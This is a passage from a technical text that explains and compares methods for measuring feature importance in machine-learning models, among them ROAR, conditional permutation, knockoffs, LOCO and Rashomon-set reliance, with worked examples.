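The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) says it mainly indicates which features are key in the dataset. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They concede that accuracy may not fall if other pixels carry the same information.

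Suppose that X2 is an exact copy of X1 and the classifier outputs X1. A correct explanation names X1. ROAR removes X1 and trains a new classifier, which learns to use X2 and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Removing increasing shares of the features reveals this redundancy only once every copy is gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text and handles redundancy by repeatedly masking and retraining.

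A good ROAR score can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing 90% of each photo in a bird dataset. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. Neither uses information about the model. After retraining, accuracy was 62% with scattered pixels removed and 5% with the rectangle removed, so the random rectangle would score as a far better explanation under ROAR. For the same reason, blurring an attribution map tends to improve its score, because a blurred map removes pixels in clumps. A standard blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model.

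Song and colleagues also give a small example in which the feature that determines the label may not be the one the model uses. X1 and X2 are independent coin flips, and the label is X1. One explainer names whichever of the two the model uses. A second ignores the model and always names X1. ROAR scores the second explainer higher because removing X1 always destroys the information about the label, whichever feature the model uses.

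Sarpong and Commey nevertheless call ROAR one of the more defensible tests, because it explicitly controls for the shift in the inputs. But it requires a lot of computing. Sara Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Hase and colleagues also note that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single prediction is right.

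### Filling the gap with something realistic

An analyst can also leave the classifier unchanged and make the altered inputs look more natural. Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in a photo to match its surroundings. They tested it on 1,000 photos of birds by covering the bird in different ways and having a classifier identify the species. The classifier was right for 92% of the intact photos. It still recognised 26% of the birds when they were blurred and 13% when they were covered in grey, partly because their outlines remained visible. Inpainting reduced this to 9%. Random noise did even better by this measure, at 4%, but produced images that look nothing like photos.

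The inpainter can also cause problems. When Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in the background around a bird, which it hadn't been trained to do, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. More recent generators can still add unwanted content, as the chest X-ray editor did when it kept adding an enlarged heart. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) warn in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* that large generative models can contain biases and are themselves hard to interpret.

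Even a flawless inpainter can hide what a classifier uses. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, their inpainter filled in the missing part. If a classifier relies on the wheels and the inpainter paints new ones whenever they are masked, the wheels will get a score near zero. Inpainting is also slow. Their inpainter took about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so a LIME explanation with 1,000 altered images would take more than three minutes.

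For text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the sentence fits a different label. They mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest, let the editor replace them, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. If it doesn't, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. They rate an attribution method higher when fewer words have to be replaced to change the answer.

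On film reviews, with the smallest editor and the fine-tuned Gemma, the editor had to change an average of 34% of the words to get a different answer when a simple gradient method chose the words, and 36% when they were chosen by removing one word at a time. With Kernel SHAP it had to change 44%, hardly better than the 45% for words chosen at random. Each average covers only 200 sentences and counts a sentence as 50% if its answer never changed. The results also depend on the editor, since a skilled one might reverse a review's meaning by changing words that the classifier had barely used.

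### Training the classifier on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs. During training, they add a second copy of each text with most of its words removed and give it the same label. They choose the words at random because computing real explanations during training would be far too slow. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but their accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost vanished. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this training removes all influence of the random seed.

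*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* found no loss of performance from fine-tuning on masked text, though training took roughly twice as long and was unstable on two tasks. When Jain and colleagues trained their convolutional network with half of every image blacked out, LIME's explanations became clearly better than random ones. Bhalla and colleagues train the classifier to tolerate the removal of only irrelevant regions, such as the sky in a photo of a camel. Because these regions aren't labeled in advance, their method alternates between estimating them and adjusting the classifier to ignore their removal.

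Such training can change what the classifier relies on. If X2 is a copy of X1, an ordinary classifier may use only X1. A classifier that often has to predict without X1 will learn to use X2 as well. An accurate explanation of the second classifier may therefore be wrong about the first. This doesn't matter to a company that deploys the retrained classifier, but an auditor who has to examine a classifier already in use can't use this method.

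Correcting the classifier's output takes less computation than retraining it. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear formula that converts the model's class scores for a masked input into its prediction for the intact one. With four classes, the formula has only 20 numbers to fit. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a general shift towards certain classes. The formula doesn't take into account which patches are missing, so it can undo this shift but can't recover evidence that the mask has hidden. It also requires the model's numerical scores, which some online language models don't provide.

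### Familiar inputs as a condition of faithfulness

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and if the model's training included alterations of that kind. They call the second condition "validity". Ordinary occlusion and SHAP fail it because the usual replacement values are unlike the model's training data.

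Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition by design. It learns to restore words replaced with mask tokens during training, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word. The share of masked words varies from none to all, so the model has learned what to predict when a word is missing. To measure a word's importance, the analyst masks it and records the change in the output word's score.

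Across standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate masking's effect on performance, because the other models had far more training and Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts.

The definition is stricter than the argument by Hase and colleagues, who treat misalignment as a matter of degree. A masking explanation can't be faithful under this definition if the classifier never trained on masks, even if the explanation correctly predicts every response to a mask. This is too strict for the security tester, who wants to know about those responses. It makes more sense for a bank customer who asks which parts of an application led to a refusal, because the answer shouldn't depend on how the classifier reacts to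 a blank that no applicant would submit.

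## Replacing a feature with values that fit the rest of the row

An analyst can choose a replacement value that fits the rest of the row. For example, she can replace a loan applicant's age with that of an applicant who has the same salary, occupation and years in work, rather than that of a random applicant. The altered rows then resemble real ones, so the classifier doesn't have to extrapolate. The resulting rise in its loss is the conditional importance of age.

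### From 0.50 to 0.18

To compute conditional importance, the analyst replaces feature j with a new value from its distribution given all the other features. She draws this value without looking at the label or at the old value:

conditional importance of j = loss with the new values − ordinary loss

In the two-feature example, X2 equals X1 in 90% of rows, and the classifier outputs X1, which is also the label. When X2 is 1, the analyst draws 1 for X1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The new value is the same as the old one if both match X2 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if neither does (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Accuracy therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.82, and X1 scores 0.18, compared with 0.50 under plain shuffling. X1 and X2 still differ in 10% of rows, rather than the 50% that shuffling produces.

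If the two features agree with probability q, the old and new values differ with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, so

score of X1 = 2q(1 − q)

| Probability that X1 and X2 agree | Conditional score of X1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 |

At 0.5 the features are independent, and the score equals the permutation score. At 1, X2 is a perfect copy of X1, so the only value of X1 that fits the row is the one already there. X1 then scores 0, although it is the only feature the classifier uses.

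A feature can score 0 even when no other feature is a perfect copy of it. Suppose the classifier outputs X2 and is 90% accurate. Shuffling X2 gives it a score of 0.40. But if the analyst redraws X2 to fit X1, the new value still matches the label in 90% of rows, so X2's conditional score is 0 even though the classifier depends entirely on it. X1's conditional score is also 0 because the classifier ignores it.

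Conditional importance therefore measures how much the model gains from information that only this feature provides. Fisher and colleagues also call it "core" model reliance, and use the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference. *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests* gives an example in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears among hospitals whose patients are equally ill. If a model of mortality includes both complications and severity of illness, complications may get a high permutation score, but their conditional score should be close to zero.

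For a linear model that matches the true relationship, the expected score becomes 2βⱼ² times the variance that xⱼ still has once the other features are fixed, instead of its full variance. This can lower the score sharply. In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the target was X4 + X5 + X4 × X5 plus noise, and X4 differed from X3 only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a model that matches this equation, shuffling gives X4 and X5 scores of about 4 each. Redrawing X4 to fit X3 gives it a score of only 0.04, because X3 nearly determines X4. Accordingly, the conditional scores that Ewald and colleagues computed identified only X5 as important.

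### Fitting only some of the other features

An analyst may not want the new value to fit every other column. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) gives the example of a company that has two new tests for a disease and can put only one into use. If the chosen test will be used alone, the company should compare how well each new test predicts the disease by itself. If doctors will use it alongside an established test, the company should compare how much each new test adds to that test.

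*Relative Feature Importance* lets the analyst pick a set G of features and draw the new value of feature j from its distribution given only those features. This gives permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features.

G can also include variables that are not inputs to the model. In one simulation, a linear model predicted an outcome from three features and gave x₃ a coefficient of 0.67. Another variable, C, influenced both x₃ and the outcome but was not an input. The permutation score of x₃ was clearly positive, but its score relative to C was zero because the model used x₃ only as a substitute for C.

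A second simulation shows how an auditor could use this. The model does not use X1, which might be a protected attribute such as sex, so X1 scores zero whatever G is. But X1 influences X2, which influences X3, and the model relies on X3. From the simulation's equations, the score of X3 should be about 4.2 under plain shuffling and 2.2 when the new values have to fit X1, so nearly half of the importance of X3 comes from its link with X1. When the new values have to fit X2, the score is about 0.2, and adding X1 to G changes nothing, because X1 affects X3 only through X2. If X2 is a legitimate criterion, the auditor may accept this indirect effect of X1. Another feature, X4, lost further importance when G contained X1 as well as X2, so X2 did not account for all of the connection between X4 and X1.

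A smaller set G allows more impossible rows, but *Relative Feature Importance* calls small sets highly desirable for purposes such as safety, because they test the model on a wider range of inputs and show more of how it works.

### Matches, weights and groups

In the two-feature example, the analyst can read the distribution of X1 given X2 off a table with four cells. With most real data she has to estimate it, and every estimation method makes an assumption that can be false.

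The simplest method, used by Fisher and colleagues, is to swap a feature's values only between rows that match on all the other features. But twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so many rows in a table of 10,000 may have no match. With continuous features, exact matches hardly ever occur.

Weighting avoids the search for matches. The analyst mixes every pair of rows, as in the ordinary measure by Fisher and colleagues, but gives each mixed row the weight

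w = P(x₁ given x₂) / P(x₁)

In the two-feature example, mixed rows in which X1 and X2 agree get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and those in which they differ get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error rate is 0.18, the same as before. An impossible combination gets a weight of zero. The weights give an unbiased estimate if the analyst knows both probabilities, but she usually doesn't know the probability of x₁ given x₂.

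A less strict kind of matching shuffles a feature's values within groups of similar rows. *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests* derives the groups from the forest. For each tree, it takes the points where the tree splits the other features, extends each split across the whole table to form a grid, and shuffles the feature within each cell. In its simulations, the grid used only features whose correlation with the shuffled one was at least 0.2. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* explains that "conditional" in the method's name refers to these associated features, and acknowledges that the name may mislead.

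Shuffling a feature within cells assumes that it is independent of the other features inside each cell. If a tree splits x₂ only at 0.5, a row with an x₂ of 0.05 can still receive an x₁ from a row where both are 0.45. This seems to have mattered in the simulation with twelve features, four of them correlated at 0.9, where the new scores of x₁ and x₂ were almost equal to those of two independent features with coefficients of the same size. In a model that matches the simulation's equation, exact conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ would be only about 13% of those for the independent features, because the other correlated features explain all but 13% of their variance. Shuffling within the grid's cells therefore probably still broke much of the correlation. The paper treats the near-equal scores as a success because they reflected the coefficients better than the earlier scores did.

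Finer cells make the score too low instead, because shuffling within a cell that has only one row changes nothing. According to the 2008 paper, conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory, but Debeer and Strobl warn that it limits the effect of the shuffle.

They also found faults in how the original software chose which features to condition on. For continuous features, it tested only for straight-line relationships, so it could miss a perfect U-shaped one. It also relied on p-values, which shrink as a table grows, so in large tables it conditioned on features with only a trivial association. Their version makes the choice separately for each tree, after cutting the features at that tree's split points. This detects curved relationships and gives more stable scores, but it reduces the dependence on table size without removing it. An adjustable threshold sets how strong the evidence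 of association must be. At the highest setting, the method conditions on nothing and gives the ordinary permutation score.

These versions work only for forests. According to Ewald and colleagues, Molnar and colleagues extended the idea to any model by using trees to estimate how the features depend on each other. The groups these trees form still have to be neither too coarse nor too fine. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method in *LUCID* on data with an interaction structure and found errors as large as those of plain shuffling.

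### Shuffling what a regression can't predict

Fisher and colleagues propose another method for continuous features:

1. Fit a regression that predicts feature j from the other features.
2. Subtract each prediction from the true value to get a residual, the part that the regression can't predict.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its own prediction.

An applicant with a predicted age of 50 might receive another applicant's residual of +4, giving a new age of 54. The method needs no matches, and the regression can be any machine-learning model. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) builds on the same principle, keeping the part of a feature that depends on the other features and shuffling only the independent part.

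This assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. The two-feature example violates that assumption. The regression predicts 0.9 for X1 when X2 is 1, and 0.1 when X2 is 0, so a row with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 has a residual of 0.9. If the shuffle moves that residual to a row where X2 is 1, the new value of X1 is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, although X1 can only be 0 or 1.

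Even a perfect regression can miss the dependence entirely. For random points on a circle, as in the earlier example, the best prediction of the vertical coordinate is 0 for every horizontal coordinate. The residual equals the vertical coordinate itself, so shuffling the residuals is the same as shuffling the column, and most of the new points don't lie on the circle.

### Knockoffs and learned samplers

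Statisticians designed knockoffs, which are artificial copies of a table's features, to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. A valid set of knockoffs carries no information about the label beyond what the original features carry, and swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. An analyst can therefore replace one feature with its knockoff and get rows that could have come from the data. The simulations in *Relative Feature Importance* used knockoffs as their replacement values.

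The analyst needs a good model of how all the features vary together to construct knockoffs. If that model is wrong, the new rows can again contain impossible combinations of values. A knockoff can also resemble its original too closely. An exact duplicate of the table meets the formal conditions, but substituting it changes no predictions, so every feature scores zero. The software therefore has to make the copies as different from the originals as the conditions allow.

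Other samplers learn the distribution from the data and draw from it. Burk and colleagues compare several in their R package:

- A Gaussian sampler assumes that all features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. It is fast, but handles only continuous features and fails when the relationships are curved.
- Conditional inference trees make no such assumption and accept categories as well as numbers. They estimate the distribution within groups of rows, so they need enough rows in each group.
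- Adversarial random forests, which model all the features jointly, are the most flexible of these samplers and take more computation.

Modelling all the features jointly gets harder as their number grows. Wang and colleagues added up to 20 columns of pure noise to their test data, which left the correct scores unchanged. Errors rose sharply for scores based on adversarial random forests but changed much less with DR-BART, which combines many small decision trees to estimate the distribution of one feature given the rest.

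### Moving to normal scores first

Borgonovo and colleagues show that residual shuffling can produce points outside the region of the data even when it mostly preserves the correlation. They drew two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Plain shuffling moved many points far from the originals. Residual shuffling kept them closer but put some outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, adding a residual of 0.05 to a predicted value of 0.98 gives 1.03.

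They fix this by changing the scale before shuffling. They replace each value with its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. They then regress, shuffle the residuals and convert the results back to the original scale. A new score of 2.5 corresponds to the 99.4th percentile of the original feature, which is high but still within its range.

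Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original data if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that the normal scores of all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution, whatever the shapes of the individual columns. This assumption can fail. This version also fails for the points on a circle, because the average normal score of the vertical coordinate is still 0 at every horizontal position. Borgonovo and colleagues also apply knockoffs to the normal scores, under the same assumption.

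They connect both kinds of importance score to variance-based indices, which engineers have long used to study simulations. The total index of a feature is the average variance that a model's output still has when every other feature is fixed:

total index of j = ½ × average of (output with the new value − original output)²

The total index is half the average squared change in the model's output when a feature's value is replaced with one drawn from its distribution given the other features. The average is halved because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. If the model predicts perfectly, its original output equals the target, so the rise in squared error equals the average squared change, and the conditional score is exactly twice the total index. Drawing new values independently of the other features gives a different index, and the permutation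 score is twice that index.

This gave Borgonovo and colleagues reference values for the ten-feature equation by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in which x₁ and x₂ can be correlated:

| Feature | Coefficient | Reference score without correlation | Conditional reference score at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
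| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The small rises in the last three rows must be numerical error, since the correlation between x₁ and x₂ doesn't affect those features. The fall for x₁ and x₂ is real, and their correct conditional scores are below that of x₇, even though its coefficient is half as large as theirs.

Borgonovo and colleagues trained linear models, neural networks and random forests on 2,000 rows, and repeated this 50 times. With a correlation of 0.9, both their methods came close to the reference scores for the linear models and networks, while the forests' scores varied more. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou judged success differently, counting a ranking as correct when it followed the order of the coefficients. By that standard, x₁ ranks too high in a forest's permutation scores and too low in accurate conditional scores.

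The choice of method matters more in their second test, which uses 506 rows of Boston housing data. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which explained 92% of the variation in house prices on held-out rows. Plain shuffling gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model with ZN shuffled did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. With normal scores and shuffled residuals, ZN scored 0.72, and TAX and RAD ranked highest. SHAP had the same problem as plain shuffling. It assigned TAX a contribution of 448 to a predicted price of 6, and some of the predictions used to calculate that contribution were around −1,000.

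Extrapolation affected the other two models less. For the neural network, RAD's score was about four times as high with plain shuffling as with residual shuffling on normal scores, but both methods ranked the same features at the top. The forest's scores barely depended on the method. A forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so it can't predict a price of −1,000 for any input.

### Small steps

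Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots show how a model's prediction changes along one feature, and they avoid distant values without a sampler. The analyst cuts the feature's range into K intervals. For each row, she moves the feature to the lower and then the upper end of the interval that contains it, and records the difference between the two predictions. She averages the differences within each interval and plots the running total of the averages from left to right. No value moves further than the width of one interval.

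Borgonovo and colleagues turn these differences into two importance scores. The first is half the average squared difference. It depends heavily on the number of intervals, because more intervals mean smaller steps, which cause smaller changes. For a linear model with a coefficient of 1 and a feature between 0 and 1, the score is 0.005 with 10 intervals and 0.00005 with 100. In the ten-feature test, neither its values nor its ranking came close to the reference.

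The second score divides each difference by the width of the interval and squares the result, which gives a squared slope. It then rescales the average squared slope by the variances of the feature and the outcome. For linear models, the number of intervals no longer affects the score. In the ten-feature test, this score gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, with or without correlation. It follows the coefficients, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou wanted, rather than the conditional reference scores.

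Slopes suit smooth models better than classifiers with a sharp threshold. Suppose a classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a salary of $40,000. Only the interval containing the threshold shows any difference, and narrowing that interval makes its slope steeper. With ten times as many intervals, the second score is ten times as high, although the classifier is the same. A yes-or-no feature, such as X1 in the two-feature example, has no small steps, only the full one from 0 to 1.

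### A score for one case

LUCID, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gives a conditional score to each case instead of one score for the whole table. For a given row, it draws many plausible values for the feature, runs the model on each and averages the loss between the new predictions and the original one. It doesn't need labels. With squared error, the score splits into two parts:

score = variance of the new predictions + (original prediction − average new prediction)²

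Wang and colleagues call the first part dispersion and the second displacement. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying. Three other salaries would fit the rest of the application equally well, and they give predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These predictions average 0.5, so the dispersion is 0.06, the displacement is 0.3² = 0.09 and the score is 0.15. For a second applicant with the same alternatives and an original prediction of 0.5, the displacement is zero but the score is still 0.06. The salary matters to the second prediction because another plausible salary could have changed it.

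A score of zero can mean that the model doesn't use the feature for this case, that the other features determine its value, or that every plausible value leads to the same prediction.

Scores for individual rows show patterns that are lost in averages. One of the simulated models outputs x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₂ otherwise, so x₁ and x₂ have the same global importance, but only one of them matters in any given row. LIME and SHAP gave x₁ a non-zero score even in rows where the model did not use it. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day mattered most during the morning and evening commutes on working days, a pattern largely absent on other days.

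Scores for single rows also require a more accurate sampler than the global average does. In another simulation, x₂ is a standard normal feature, and x₁ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of |x₂|. The model outputs x₁. The correct score for a row is x₁² + x₂², but residual shuffling gives x₁² + 1 because it mixes residuals from narrow and wide parts of the data. Both formulas average 2 over all rows, so the global score is right. But for a row in which both features are 0.1, the correct score is 0.02 and residual shuffling gives 1.01.

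Wang and colleagues compared several samplers on five simulated data sets for which they could calculate the correct scores. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores for x₁:

| Data | DR-BART | Adversarial forest | Tree groups | Residuals | Residuals of normal scores | Plain shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.022 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.008 |
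| Correlated features | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 4.431 |
| Changing spread | 0.449 | 0.454 | 1.173 | 2.685 | 2.485 | 2.065 |
| Interaction | 0.401 | 1.298 | 83.329 | 1.809 | 4.315 | 83.135 |
| Extreme tail | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.269 |

DR-BART, the sampler LUCID uses, had the best average rank. Shuffling residuals of normal scores did worse than plain shuffling on three of the five data sets. Two of that method's developers, Borgonovo and Rudin, also worked on LUCID. When features were independent, plain shuffling beat DR-BART because there was no dependence to preserve and DR-BART could only add errors.

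### When the sampler is wrong

With each of these methods, the analyst no longer has to trust the classifier in regions without data, but she does have to trust a second model of how the features depend on each other. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou make this point in the subtitle of their paper, which includes the words "there is no free variable importance".

A small error in the second model, which samples the new values, can produce the same kind of impossible rows as plain shuffling, only closer to the data. The earlier example model outputs 10 × (X1 − X2) for two identical features, and its target is unrelated to them and has a variance of 1. If the sampled values typically miss X2 by 0.1, the model's outputs are typically off by 1, and its mean squared error doubles from 1 to 2. X1 then appears to matter, although its correct conditional score is 0.

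The effect of such rows on the scores depends on the loss. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss has an upper limit, the error in the scores shrinks at least as fast as the error in the estimated distribution. With the error rate as the loss, a sampler that puts 5% of its probability in the wrong place can change a score by at most 0.05. Squared error has no upper limit when the predictions have none, so a few extreme predictions can dominate the average.

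Two reasonable samplers can give very different scores. On the Boston data, ZN scored 0.72 with shuffled residuals but 54 with knockoffs. Both methods used normal scores, and they should give the same result if the Gaussian copula assumption holds and the model is perfect. At least one of those conditions must have failed, but these two results aren't enough to tell which.

One partial check is to plot the model's predictions for the altered rows next to its predictions for the real ones. When Borgonovo and colleagues did this for the Boston regression, plain shuffling of ZN produced a long, heavy tail of extreme predicted prices, and their residual method removed most of it. This check can expose a sampler that strays too far from the data, but not one that stays too close to the original values, because the predictions then look normal even though the scores are too low.

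## Retraining without a feature and comparing equally accurate models

To draw plausible new values for a feature, an analyst needs a second model of how the features depend on each other. She can avoid that model, and impossible rows as well, by deleting the feature's column and training a new classifier on the remaining columns. The rise in loss is the feature's leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score:

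LOCO score of j = loss of the model trained without j − loss of the model trained on all features

### What a new classifier can recover

In the two-feature example, the label is X1, and X2 equals X1 in 90% of rows. Without X1, the best classifier outputs X2 and is 90% accurate, so X1 has a LOCO score of 0.10. Without X2, a retrained classifier is still always right, so X2 scores 0. If the two features agree with probability q ≥ 0.5, the LOCO score of X1 is 1 − q.

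| Probability that X1 and X2 agree | Permutation score of X1 | Conditional score | LOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling X1 gives the old classifier a random value, and a conditional redraw gives it a value that fits X2 but is still partly random. A classifier retrained without X1 can use X2 itself as the best estimate of X1, so it loses the least accuracy. It also avoids extrapolating, because its training and test rows are all real rows with the X1 column removed.

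In a variant called permute-and-relearn, the analyst shuffles the column instead of deleting it, trains a new model on the shuffled table and scores that model on the original rows:

permute-and-relearn score of j = loss of the model trained with j shuffled − loss of the original model

The shuffled column contains no information about the label, so a good learning algorithm gives it almost no weight. X1 scores 0.10 here too. Shuffling spreads the training rows over all combinations of values, including the real ones, so the new model does not have to extrapolate to the original rows. Hooker and Mentch explain that keeping the column also keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

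Neither score measures how much the original classifier uses the feature. That classifier outputs X1 and could only guess without it, yet X1 scores only 0.10. The score is low because the learning procedure can reach 90% accuracy without X1. Fisher and colleagues call this approach "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the algorithm. In the table with salaries in both dollars and euros, the dollar column has a LOCO score of 0, although the bank's classifier depends on it entirely. ROAR, the image test that removes pixels and retrains, has the same limitation.

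### Half the conditional score

For linear models with squared error, Hooker and Mentch show that the scores from retraining and from conditional redraws nearly agree, up to a factor of 2. Their result assumes that each feature depends linearly on the others. Deleting feature j then raises the loss per row by about

βⱼ² × the variance that xⱼ still has once the other features are fixed

and a conditional redraw raises it by twice as much. As in ordinary permutation, the factor of 2 comes from the randomness of the new values, which retraining avoids.

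The scores of 0.10 and 0.18 in the two-feature example don't have this ratio because the classifier has to output either 0 or 1. If it could output 0.9 when X2 is 1 and 0.1 when X2 is 0, its squared error without X1 would be 0.09, half of 0.18.

Hooker and Mentch also computed these scores for their ten-feature equation, using 10 simulated data sets of 200 rows. LOCO, permute-and-relearn and conditional redraws gave the same order of importance, apart from random variation, for forests, neural networks and linear models. When x₁ and x₂ were strongly correlated, all three methods ranked the pair lower than its coefficients would suggest, whereas plain shuffling had ranked it too high for forests and networks.

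### Temperature and bicycles

Hooker and Mentch then compared two of the methods on real data, using a random forest trained to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They ranked the features by the forest's standard out-of-bag permutation scores and again by permute-and-relearn. Many features had similar ranks both times, but temperature ranked high by the out-of-bag scores and low by permute-and-relearn. They warn that an analyst who chose features by permutation score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, harming later analysis.

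The difference has at least two possible causes. Shuffling the temperature creates hot winter days, and the forest's bad predictions for those days could raise the shuffling score. A retrained forest can probably infer much of the temperature from other columns, such as the season, which would lower the retraining score even if the original forest used temperature heavily. Nobody knows the correct ranking for real rentals, so the comparison can't show how much each cause contributed.

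### The cost of retraining

For the table of breast tumours with 30 measurements, LOCO requires training 30 more forests, while permutation requires none. LOCO also requires the training data and the learning algorithm, which an outside auditor of a proprietary classifier usually lacks. Two forests trained on the same table with different random seeds will differ slightly in accuracy, so the analyst may have to train several forests on each set of features before she can trust a small LOCO score.

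*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) describes how, with squared error, the usual confidence intervals for LOCO can fail near zero, where an analyst needs them to tell whether a feature is useless. They can fail because LOCO is then the average of a squared difference, and estimates of such a quantity behave differently near zero than elsewhere. Verdinelli and Wasserman add a small term to the standard error, which keeps the intervals valid but makes them wider than necessary near zero.

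### Taking the correlation out of the score

Their main concern is that LOCO scores shrink towards zero as features become more correlated, even when the features' relationship to the outcome stays the same. The LOCO score for x₁ in the ten-feature equation should be 0.083 without correlation and less than 0.02 at a correlation of 0.9. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) confirms that permutation scores in linear models don't shrink this way.

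Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a decorrelated version of LOCO. It is the score that the feature would get if it were independent of the other features and the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way. Let m(x, z) be the average outcome when the feature is x and the others are z, and let m₀(z) be the average of m(x, z) over all values of x in the data, whether or not they occur together with z. Then

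decorrelated score = average of (m(x, z) − m₀(z))², with x and z drawn independently

In the two-feature example, m₀ is 0.5 for every value of X2, so X1's decorrelated score is 0.25, compared with an ordinary LOCO score of 0.09 under squared error. In a linear model, the decorrelated score is βⱼ² times the full variance of xⱼ, which is half the permutation score.

Like permutation, this approach requires extrapolation, because computing m₀ takes the average outcome for combinations of x and z that hardly ever occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that their general estimator can behave poorly for this reason. One fix they mention is to drop any other feature whose correlation with x is above 0.5 before computing LOCO, though they call this somewhat ad hoc. Their main solution is to assume that the outcome is βx plus some unrestricted function of the other features, optionally with interaction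 terms. The analyst can then estimate β where there are plenty of rows and apply it where there are none. The result is reliable only if the effect of x has the same form in both places.

Correlation thus no longer changes the quantity the analyst is estimating, but it widens the confidence interval, as it does for an ordinary regression coefficient. If a feature is an exact copy of another, the interval becomes infinitely wide. In a follow-up, *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this result is sensible, because one can't determine such a feature's importance from the data. For the dollar and euro salaries, LOCO estimates each column's importance as zero with high confidence, while the decorrelated version can't estimate it.

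In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that LOCO, normalised LOCO and Shapley values underestimated the importance of the correlated features, while decorrelated LOCO did not. But whether a low score is an underestimate depends on the score's purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that an importance score need not always be free of the influence of correlation. A score meant to measure what a new medical test adds to an established one should fall when the two tests nearly duplicate each other.

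### All the models that predict well

LOCO compares the original model with one alternative. There may be many other models that predict almost as well, and they may use the feature to different degrees. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues study all of these models together. Their Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is close to that of a reference model:

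loss of the model ≤ loss of the reference model + ε

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the set. If the maximum is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high minimum means that every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature.

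The two-feature example is small enough to list every possible classifier. Two yes-or-no features allow 16, and only four of those have an error rate of 0.10 or less. Reliance here is the rise in the error rate after shuffling a feature, rather than a ratio.

| Classifier's output | Error rate | Reliance on X1 | Reliance on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
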